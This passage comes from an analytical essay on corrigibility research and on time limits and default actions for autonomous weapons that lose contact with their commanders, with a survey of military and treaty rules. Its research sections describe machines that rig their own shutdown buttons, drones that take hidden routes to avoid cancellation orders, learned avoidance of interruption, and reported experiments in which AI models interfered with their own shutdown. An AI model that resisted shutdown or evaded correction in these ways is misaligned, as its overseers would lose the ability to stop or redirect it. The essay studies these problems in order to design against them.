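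The second flaw is an incentive to arrange a shutdown whenever things go badly. Soares and colleagues illustrated this with a coin toss worth 10 for heads and 0 for tails, so that simply watching the toss has an expected utility of 5. Suppose the machine first builds an arm that presses its shutdown button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, so the expected utility without a shutdown is 10. The correction gives the machine the same amount when the button is pressed, so building the arm raises its expected utility from 5 to 10. A drone with a 50 percent chance of finding a launcher could similarly gain by reporting a fault to prompt a recall whenever it found nothing.

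Soares and colleagues thought that a different kind of reasoning about hypothetical events might fix the second flaw, but that the first was fairly fundamental to the method. More than a decade later, *The Veto Variable* (2026) still describes stable indifference to correction as an unsolved design problem. *Corrigibility Transformation* offers a way to convert any goal into one under which a system accepts updates. It reports that the new goal meets four of the five requirements set by Soares and colleagues, and it provides an extension for the fifth, that any machines the system creates must also accept shutdown.

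*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can meet all five requirements across a broad class of problems, which includes some where the machine can permanently replace its own rewards with higher ones. A drone's route planner normally cannot do this, so the proof does not rule out a satisfactory reward function for a particular weapon.

*The Oversight Game* describes Nayebi's alternative, which ranks values in strict order so that no amount of a lower value can outweigh a higher one. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also argues for such values. If the drone ranked staying correctable above destroying targets, no bridge would be valuable enough to justify flying behind the hills. But a simple version of the rule could keep the drone on the airfield, where the signal is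 strongest. Designers would have to decide how reliable the radio contact needs to be, and let the drone attack the bridge only if it can maintain that contact.

### Safe interruptibility

Machines that learn from rewards can learn to avoid interruptions without planning to. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Trying to fetch a box therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay inside. It neglects the more important job because of an interruption that was meant to protect it from the rain.

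Orseau and Armstrong call a learning method safely interruptible if interruptions do not change what it eventually learns to do. Whether a method has this property can depend on one term in its calculations. Many methods estimate the value of each action by adding the reward $r$ to the value of what comes next, multiplied by a discount $\gamma$ for the delay. Q-learning uses the best action available in the next situation $s'$:

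$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

A similar method called Sarsa uses the action $a'$ that the machine actually takes next:

$$r + \gamma\, Q(s', a')$$

If an interruption forces the robot to go back inside, Sarsa includes that forced action in its estimate and learns a lower value for going out. Q-learning's estimate isn't affected, because it uses the best action outside, which is still to carry the box. Orseau and Armstrong made Sarsa safely interruptible by replacing the forced action in the estimate with one the robot would have chosen itself.

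The guarantee holds only in the long run, and only if the machine keeps trying every action in every situation indefinitely. As *The Veto Variable* notes, it also depends on the learning method. Orseau and Armstrong did not know whether they could easily extend it to methods that adjust a policy directly, a common way of training neural networks. Their proofs also let the machine ignore some interruptions early on so that it can keep exploring, which is harmless in a simulator but hardly acceptable in an armed drone.

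For an autonomous weapon, this work is mainly useful in training. If a drone always loses points when it is recalled in simulation, it may learn to avoid the places where it tends to be recalled. A safely interruptible method would prevent this by preserving the original objective, which Orseau and Armstrong assume is correct. It does not help the weapon adopt a new one. The trained weapon also acts as though nobody will interrupt it again, so it does not prepare for a ceasefire at a known hour. Orseau and Armstrong left such scheduled interruptions as an open problem.

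### Incomplete preferences

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proved three theorems about when a machine will interfere with its shutdown button. The first shows that, under six conditions on its preferences and planning, a machine that prefers the button unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it, and one that prefers it pressed will try to get it pressed. The second implies that a useful machine will usually have such a preference. The third shows that a machine that accepts a loss now for a larger gain later will in some cases also accept a loss now to influence a later shutdown, and the more patient it is, the more it will give up. This is more worrying for a drone that loiters for days than for a missile that flies for two minutes.

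The second theorem relies on completeness, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, under which a machine that has no preference between two options must be exactly indifferent. Even a small improvement to one option then makes the machine prefer that option. Thornley's example is a machine that discovers between zero and five facts in either a short or a long run. If it always prefers more facts in runs of the same length, it can be indifferent in at most 6 of the 36 comparisons between a short run and a long one. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one of the runs and so has a reason to influence when it shuts down.

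Thornley proposes giving up completeness, so that the machine has preferences only between runs of the same length. Such a drone would rather destroy three trucks than two in a one-hour flight. But it would have no preference between two trucks in one hour and five trucks in three hours, and adding a sixth truck to the longer flight would not change this. It would therefore have no reason to sacrifice anything to make its flight longer.

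*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports a test in which Cullen and colleagues trained software agents to collect coins on a small grid. The agents could extend a run by moving onto a button. The training rewarded them for collecting coins efficiently, whatever the length of the run, and for choosing each length equally often. They learned to do both almost perfectly.

Thorstad objects that this makes the agents much less useful whenever a longer run is better. If a short run offers one coin and a long run offers 100, an agent that chooses each half the time collects 50.5 coins on average instead of 100. Such a loss might be acceptable for a drone searching for trucks, but not for a gun defending a ship, which would switch itself off half the times it had the opportunity.

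Indifference to how long it runs also does not make a machine indifferent to its objective. Suppose headquarters replaces "destroy the bridge" with "watch the bridge" during a three-hour flight. The flight lasts three hours either way, so the drone can still prefer destroying the bridge, and may hide behind the hills to protect that objective. To benefit from Thornley's approach, headquarters would have to end the first mission completely and then start a new one. Thornley similarly suggests shutting down AI systems that serve people's old wishes and creating new systems.

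### Which premises hold for real weapons

These proposals all address machines that satisfy the three premises, which most existing autonomous weapons do not satisfy. Soares and colleagues wrote that it is easy to make simple machines shut down at the press of a button, and that the problem arises only when a machine can consider alternatives such as disabling the button. Thornley gives the example of DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero, which has no information about the people who could switch it off and no means of stopping them, so its goals do not affect whether it shuts down.

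| Type of decision rule | Ranks outcomes by its objective? | Can foresee a reset? | Can act to prevent one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold, as in Harpy | No | No | No |
| Policy trained by reward | Not explicitly | Only as a pattern learned in training | Only through learned habits |
| Planner that models targets and fuel | Yes | No | Only by accident |
| Planner that also models its radio link and headquarters | Yes | Yes | Yes |

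A threshold rule has no model of its operators, so it cannot resist them. If somebody changes the stored threshold, it applies the new one. A weapon using such a rule may still attack after its commanders have changed their minds, but only because the new instruction did not reach it or its software could not use it. Colijn and Podar warn of a recalled unit that keeps fighting because the recall contradicts its objective to "defend at all costs". Their scenario is hypothetical, and they give no example of a real weapon that has resisted an order this way.

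McKenney and Ruml's simulated navy ship satisfied the first premise but not the second, because its model did not include a headquarters that might change the costs it was minimising. Such a planner could send a drone behind the hills because the route was shorter, and the drone could miss an order as a result, but the planner would never choose the route in order to miss the order.

Designers trying to make a weapon easier to control could give it the missing information it needs to avoid a cancellation. A planner that keeps a drone in radio contact needs a map of where the signal reaches. If it also learns from past flights how often headquarters cancels attacks, it can calculate that the hidden route scores 9 and the direct route 7. Leaving cancellations out of the model would remove the incentive to hide, but then the planner could not save fuel for a recall.

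Language models have much broader knowledge, including that people can shut them down. *ShutdownMod* (2026) reports that some AI models have interfered with their own shutdown in experiments, though Thorstad notes that clearer instructions eliminated the behaviour in several leading models. How much this matters for a weapon depends on the model's role. A model has many opportunities to resist a later order if it plans the route, operates the radio and decides which messages to act on, but little opportunity if it only translates an order into a fixed form before launch.

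Thorstad also doubts that a machine with such broad knowledge would necessarily resist. It may have several goals, including respect for people's wishes, and an urgent request to stop is evidence that continuing would be harmful. Thorstad compares such a machine to a dog that would rather eat something it found in the street but drops it when told to. Thornley, by contrast, doubts that engineers could train AI systems to have a general and strong enough aversion to interfering with a shutdown button, because engineers cannot yet predict the systems' behaviour well enough.

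Thorstad's argument concerns machines that might cause a catastrophe for all humanity. He finds it hard to believe that such a machine would ignore emphatic warnings if it had any concern for people. A weapon can do serious harm by ignoring a single order, such as an order to stop after a ceasefire. Its designers have also given it a goal that involves killing people, so they cannot rely on a general reluctance to cause harm to make it obey.

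## Weapons that can no longer be reached

Even a weapon designed to follow every order can't receive one after its link fails. Somebody has to choose its default action, which is what it does without a link, before launch. For a drone built without an antenna, like those that attacked the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, the default action applies from take-off.

A good default action also removes one reason for a weapon to avoid correction. The drone in the earlier example flew behind the hills because the hidden route scored 9 and the direct route scored 7. If the drone has to hold fire whenever it is out of contact, the hidden route gains nothing and loses a point for fuel, so it scores −1. The drone then takes the direct route, even though the value assigned to the bridge hasn't changed.

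The weapon must first detect that it has lost contact. If headquarters sends a message only when something changes, a jammed weapon cannot tell whether a message was lost or its orders are unchanged. Headquarters can instead send a short confirmation every ten minutes. If the link randomly loses one message in ten, one missing confirmation is weak evidence of lost contact, but the chance of losing any given three in a row is only one in a thousand. Designers could have the weapon begin its default action after three missed confirmations, half an hour after the last one it received. The weapon only has to listen for these messages, so it need not reveal its position by replying.

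### Five default actions

| Default action | Where it fits best | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Flights of a few minutes | Attacks that commanders no longer want |
| Hold fire and wait | Links that often come back | Targets escape, or an enemy missile gets through |
| Return | Reusable aircraft with fuel to spare | Friendly air defences mistake it for an enemy |
| Self-neutralise | Weapons that cannot get home | The mechanism fails, or the army loses a weapon it still needed |
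| Attack only targets approved earlier | Fixed military sites | The approval is out of date |

Holding fire keeps the other options open, because the weapon can resume its mission if the link returns. But an aircraft cannot circle forever, so designers also have to decide what it does next.

A drone with ten hours of fuel and a base two hours away must turn back by the eighth hour. It then approaches its own side's air defences without a working link, much as the British Tornado approached Kuwait in 2003 without a working identification system.

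Self-neutralisation makes a weapon harmless without blowing it up, so the enemy may recover it and study its software. Self-destruction makes this harder, but it causes an explosion wherever the weapon is. Planners can reduce this danger by choosing a harmless impact point beforehand, as in the Golden Horde tests.

Restricting a weapon to targets that people have already approved stops it from choosing new ones but doesn't keep the approvals up to date. The drone would still destroy the bridge that its own army had decided to cross in the afternoon.

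Designers can combine these actions. A drone might wait twenty minutes, then fly home if it has enough fuel or neutralise itself if it does not. These steps depend only on a clock and a fuel gauge, which still work when the radio link is jammed.

### A time limit for a stale objective

Suppose an objective lapses at a constant rate of $r$ per hour and the weapon has no way to notice. After $t$ hours, the probability that commanders still want the objective pursued is $e^{-rt}$. If an hour of operation gains $b$ while the objective is valid and costs $h$ once it is not, the expected value of operating at time $t$ is, per hour,

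$$b\,e^{-rt} - h\,(1-e^{-rt})$$

This starts at $b$ and falls steadily. The weapon should stop when it reaches zero, which happens at

$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\frac{b+h}{h}$$

If $r$ is 0.05, $b$ is 1 and $h$ is 4, the limit is about 4.5 hours. Raising $h$ to 9 cuts it to about 2.1 hours. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured $r$ for a real campaign.

| Rate of lapse per hour | Limit if h = 1 | Limit if h = 4 | Limit if h = 9 | Limit if h = 99 |
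|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69 hours | 22 hours | 10.5 hours | 1 hour |
| 0.05 | 14 hours | 4.5 hours | 2.1 hours | 12 minutes |
| 0.10 | 7 hours | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours | 6 minutes |

With $r$ at 0.05 and $h$ at 4, a weapon that stops after 4.5 hours has a total expected value of about 2.1. One that runs for ten hours has an expected value of about −0.65, because the losses in the later hours exceed the gains in the earlier ones.

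At the limit, the probability that the objective is still valid equals $h/(b+h)$, which is the engagement threshold applied to the objective instead of the target. If attacking on a stale objective is as bad as a false engagement, a designer who requires 90 percent confidence in a target should require the same confidence in the objective. The same test works when the rate isn't constant. For example, if talks will end at midnight with an even chance of producing a ceasefire, a weapon with $h = 9$ should stop at midnight, even if it took off at eleven.

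The time limit has to run from when a person last checked the objective. If that was two hours before launch, a limit of 2.1 hours leaves about six minutes of flight.

A cap on the number of attacks may be a useful addition to the formula, because weapons do harm by attacking, and one that meets no targets for three hours has done none. The formula also uses one average severity for every kind of lapse, from a ceasefire to a change in target ranking, and ignores lapses that affect many weapons at once. Finally, it assumes that the weapon receives no new information in flight, but detecting friendly vehicles on the bridge would be a reason for a drone to stop early.

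Planners may know the rate only roughly. If they think it lies between 0.02 and 0.10, the limit for $h = 4$ could be anywhere from 2.2 to 11 hours. Planners following a worst-case rule would choose the shorter limit.

### Mines and torpedoes that had to become harmless

Hague Convention VIII of 1907 prohibited drifting contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour after the person who laid them lost control of them. It also prohibited anchored mines that stayed live after breaking loose, and torpedoes that stayed live after missing their target. Each weapon's required default action was to disarm itself, without a signal, after an event that made it likely to hit the wrong ship.

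The rule for mines that stayed anchored was much weaker. States promised only to do their utmost to make them harmless "within a limited time", and the convention set no figure. It also applied only if every country in the war had joined it. In 1918 the American and British navies laid about 70,000 mines across the North Sea to stop German submarines. The mines could not be deactivated remotely when the war ended that November, so crews spent much of 1919 clearing them.

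Later rules on landmines did set figures. They are in the 1996 version of Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which the UN expert group meets. If an army scatters anti-personnel mines from aircraft or artillery, no more than 10 percent may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that disables it when a component such as a battery runs out, so that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days.

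For scattered anti-vehicle mines, the protocol requires similar mechanisms "to the extent feasible". These are meant to take effect when a mine no longer serves the military purpose for which it was placed, which is very close to the definition of a stale objective. A timer can only approximate that moment, since a mine cannot detect that the front has moved.

If a stale mine does nine times as much harm as a valid one does good, then by the reasoning in the time-limit formula, a 30-day limit makes sense only if the chance of the mine going stale within that time is at most 10 percent. The chance may be that low on a border that hasn't moved for years, but that is hardly plausible for a road that an army expects to use in its next advance.

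A timer also does not affect whom a mine injures while it is live. Partly for this reason, the 1997 Mine Ban Convention prohibited all anti-personnel mines, including those that destroy themselves. Similarly, an expiry time on an autonomous weapon with a poor target profile reduces how many mistakes the weapon can make, but not how often it makes them.

Some drones now closely resemble mines. If a drone lands beside a road and waits for a vehicle before attacking, a lawyer could argue that it is a munition set off by a vehicle's presence, and that the protocol's rules on mines apply. The argument is weaker for a drone that circles overhead, even if it has the same target and the same outdated order.

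### The Pentagon's directive

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The January 2023 version was still current in spring 2026. American law requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of any change.

The directive requires tests to show that a weapon completes its engagements within a time and area consistent with its commanders' and operators' intentions. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. If it has lost its link, it cannot get that input and has to stop. But the directive sets no maximum time, so a commander can authorise a three-day search, and the weapon would comply with the time limit even if the objective lapsed on the first afternoon.

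The directive also calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate weapons that behave in unintended ways. This helps little when a weapon's objective is out of date, because the operator's signal may not arrive and a weapon that destroys the bridge it was sent to destroy is behaving as its designers intended.

The 2012 version set a default for lost communications in semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms such as drones. These weapons attack only targets that an operator has selected. If the link failed, for example because an enemy jammed it, the weapon was not allowed to start selecting targets itself, but it could still attack a target or specific group of targets that an authorised operator had already selected. The rule did not limit how old that selection could be.

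The Pentagon must get approval from senior officials before developing a covered autonomous weapon and again before fielding it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for "urgent military need", and Congress now requires notification of such waivers. Reviewers could ask how the designers chose the expiry time and what the weapon does once that time passes. If the review is waived, nobody might ask these questions, even though constant jamming is one of the likelier reasons for urgency.

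### What the UN experts agreed

In its December 2025 draft, the UN expert group (GGE on LAWS) asked states to ensure that people can deactivate a weapon in good time "and/or" that it has a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. The draft also set limits on duration, area and the number of attacks, and would have confined weapons to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

Because of the words "and/or", a state could have met the deactivation measure with a remote off switch alone. A jammed weapon cannot receive the switch's signal, so only an onboard mechanism can deactivate a weapon that nobody can reach.

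The group then revised the text until the last evening of its final session. Its chair presented the adopted report at a preparatory meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said the report required control and human judgement, specified how people exercise them, and included measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life. At the same meeting, Austria's delegate regretted the deletion of "important paragraphs" and changes that a few delegations had demanded at the last minute. The December wording is therefore better evidence of what the drafters wanted than of what every government accepted.

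Turkey's delegate gave a narrow reading of the report shortly before its adoption, according to a United Nations transcript. On this reading, paragraph 36D permits autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human has already authorised, and nothing in the text requires constant human control in every phase of a weapon's use. If other states read the report the same way, a weapon may operate out of contact as long as somebody approved its parameters beforehand. Mission length would then be one of the few controls that still work after launch.

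Castellanos-Jankiewicz argued that the report fails to close this gap. After jamming starts, only what people did before launch can make them liable, and they may escape blame because they never saw the target. He is probably right that prosecutors would struggle to prove intent to kill a particular victim. But people choose the weapon's default action before launch. If an officer sends a drone over a town for ten hours with no expiry time, investigators can examine that decision without knowing what the drone's camera detected. Commanders also have a duty to suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful. They cannot do this once a weapon is beyond their reach, so they can only prepare for it by limiting the weapon in advance.

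A limit also needs to be in the machine that carries out the attack. In the networked weapons that Sari discussed for EJIL: Talk!, one component may find a target and another may attack it. If the order expires in the computer that finds targets but not in the drone that attacks them, the drone could still attack the last target it received.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has wanted binding limits since 2021. It said then that states should ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restrict how long, where and on what scale armed forces use the rest. It also asked for effective human supervision with timely intervention and deactivation, which would be hard to provide on long flights under jamming. A week before the UN group adopted its report, the ICRC (2026) published a working paper on what a binding treaty should contain.

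### The review conference of November 2026

The expert group could only make recommendations. It asked the convention's member states to endorse its work at their review conference in Geneva in November and to decide what should happen next. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the group's report did not fully reflect its progress but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

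A proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had majority support early in the conference. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how it was weakened. By about two o'clock on the last night, the proposal was only to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions, and an hour and a half later both had been removed. On 21 November the states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

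The expert group will work on this in 2027 and 2028, according to the legal news service Jurist. The states will decide only after the drafting whether the result will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The United States had favoured voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to it, but any of the 128 members can block a decision. The Swiss president of the conference called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

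The group therefore has two more years to discuss time limits and deactivation, but no commitment to make them binding. The landmine protocol in the same convention offers a precedent, since it already requires some weapons to disable themselves on a schedule. States that reject a ban on autonomous weapons might accept a similar rule more easily, because it limits how long a weapon operates without restricting what it may attack. But the mine rules applied to weapons that stay live for months, whereas a rule for drones would have to work within hours, during battles in which both sides jam each other.

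### The cost where jamming is constant

Armies want unsupervised weapons largely because jamming breaks radio links. The main military objection to making a drone stop soon after it loses contact is that this removes much of the advantage they wanted and gives the enemy another reason to jam it.

The time-limit example shows how much useful time can be lost when a weapon can't be reached. Suppose a drone has fuel for ten hours, with $r$ at 0.05 and $h$ at 4. With a working link, headquarters could recall the drone as soon as the objective lapsed, and it would average 7.9 useful hours. With no link and a limit of 4.5 hours, it would average 4.0. In 80 percent of flights, commanders would still want the objective pursued when the limit ran out.

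Removing the limit would not restore the link. Without a link, the choice is between 4.5 hours with an expected value of 2.1 and ten hours with an expected value of −0.65. Most of the stops look unnecessary afterwards, but nobody can tell in advance which ones, and the rest prevent attacks that do four times as much harm as valid ones do good.

This reply depends on $h$. A commander who thinks a stale attack is only as bad as a valid one is good would set $h$ at 1, which would raise the limit to 14 hours, longer than the drone can fly. Much of the disagreement about expiry is therefore about how bad unwanted attacks are, and an army that says jamming makes limits too restrictive may simply be giving little weight to the harm of unwanted attacks.

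The limit does not affect a half-hour flight, which ends long before the limit is reached. For longer flights, even a poor link helps a great deal if one message can renew the objective. If headquarters sends a renewal every hour and each has an independent 30 percent chance of arriving, there is a 76 percent chance that at least one of four will arrive. Heavy jamming would make the losses less independent and lower that chance. The renewals also need authentication, since an enemy might want to prolong an order that headquarters had cancelled.

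Designers could also let different parts of an objective expire at different times. Trucks near a town could drop off the target list after an hour, and enemy warships far out at sea could stay on it for a day. This keeps more military value than a single time limit for the whole objective. The list can still only get shorter while the weapon is out of contact.

Defensive weapons need a different calculation, because stopping them may be disastrous. If stopping while the objective is still valid causes a loss of $m$ per hour, $b+m$ replaces $b$ in the formula. With $b$ at 1, $m$ at 90, $h$ at 9 and $r$ at 0.05, the limit rises from 2.1 hours to about 48. Payne's warning about pausing against an enemy whose machines respond at once is most persuasive in such cases. It applies less to a drone searching for trucks, because an hour without one seldom decides a battle.

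Commanders can also replace a drone that has expired. Each replacement carries a newly checked objective, so if the previous drone's objective lapsed during its flight, the lapse does no further harm. If each launch subtracts 1 point, a 4.5-hour flight still has an expected value of about 1.1. If each launch subtracts 3, the expected value is negative, and an army that expects to lose contact with the drone should keep it on the ground.
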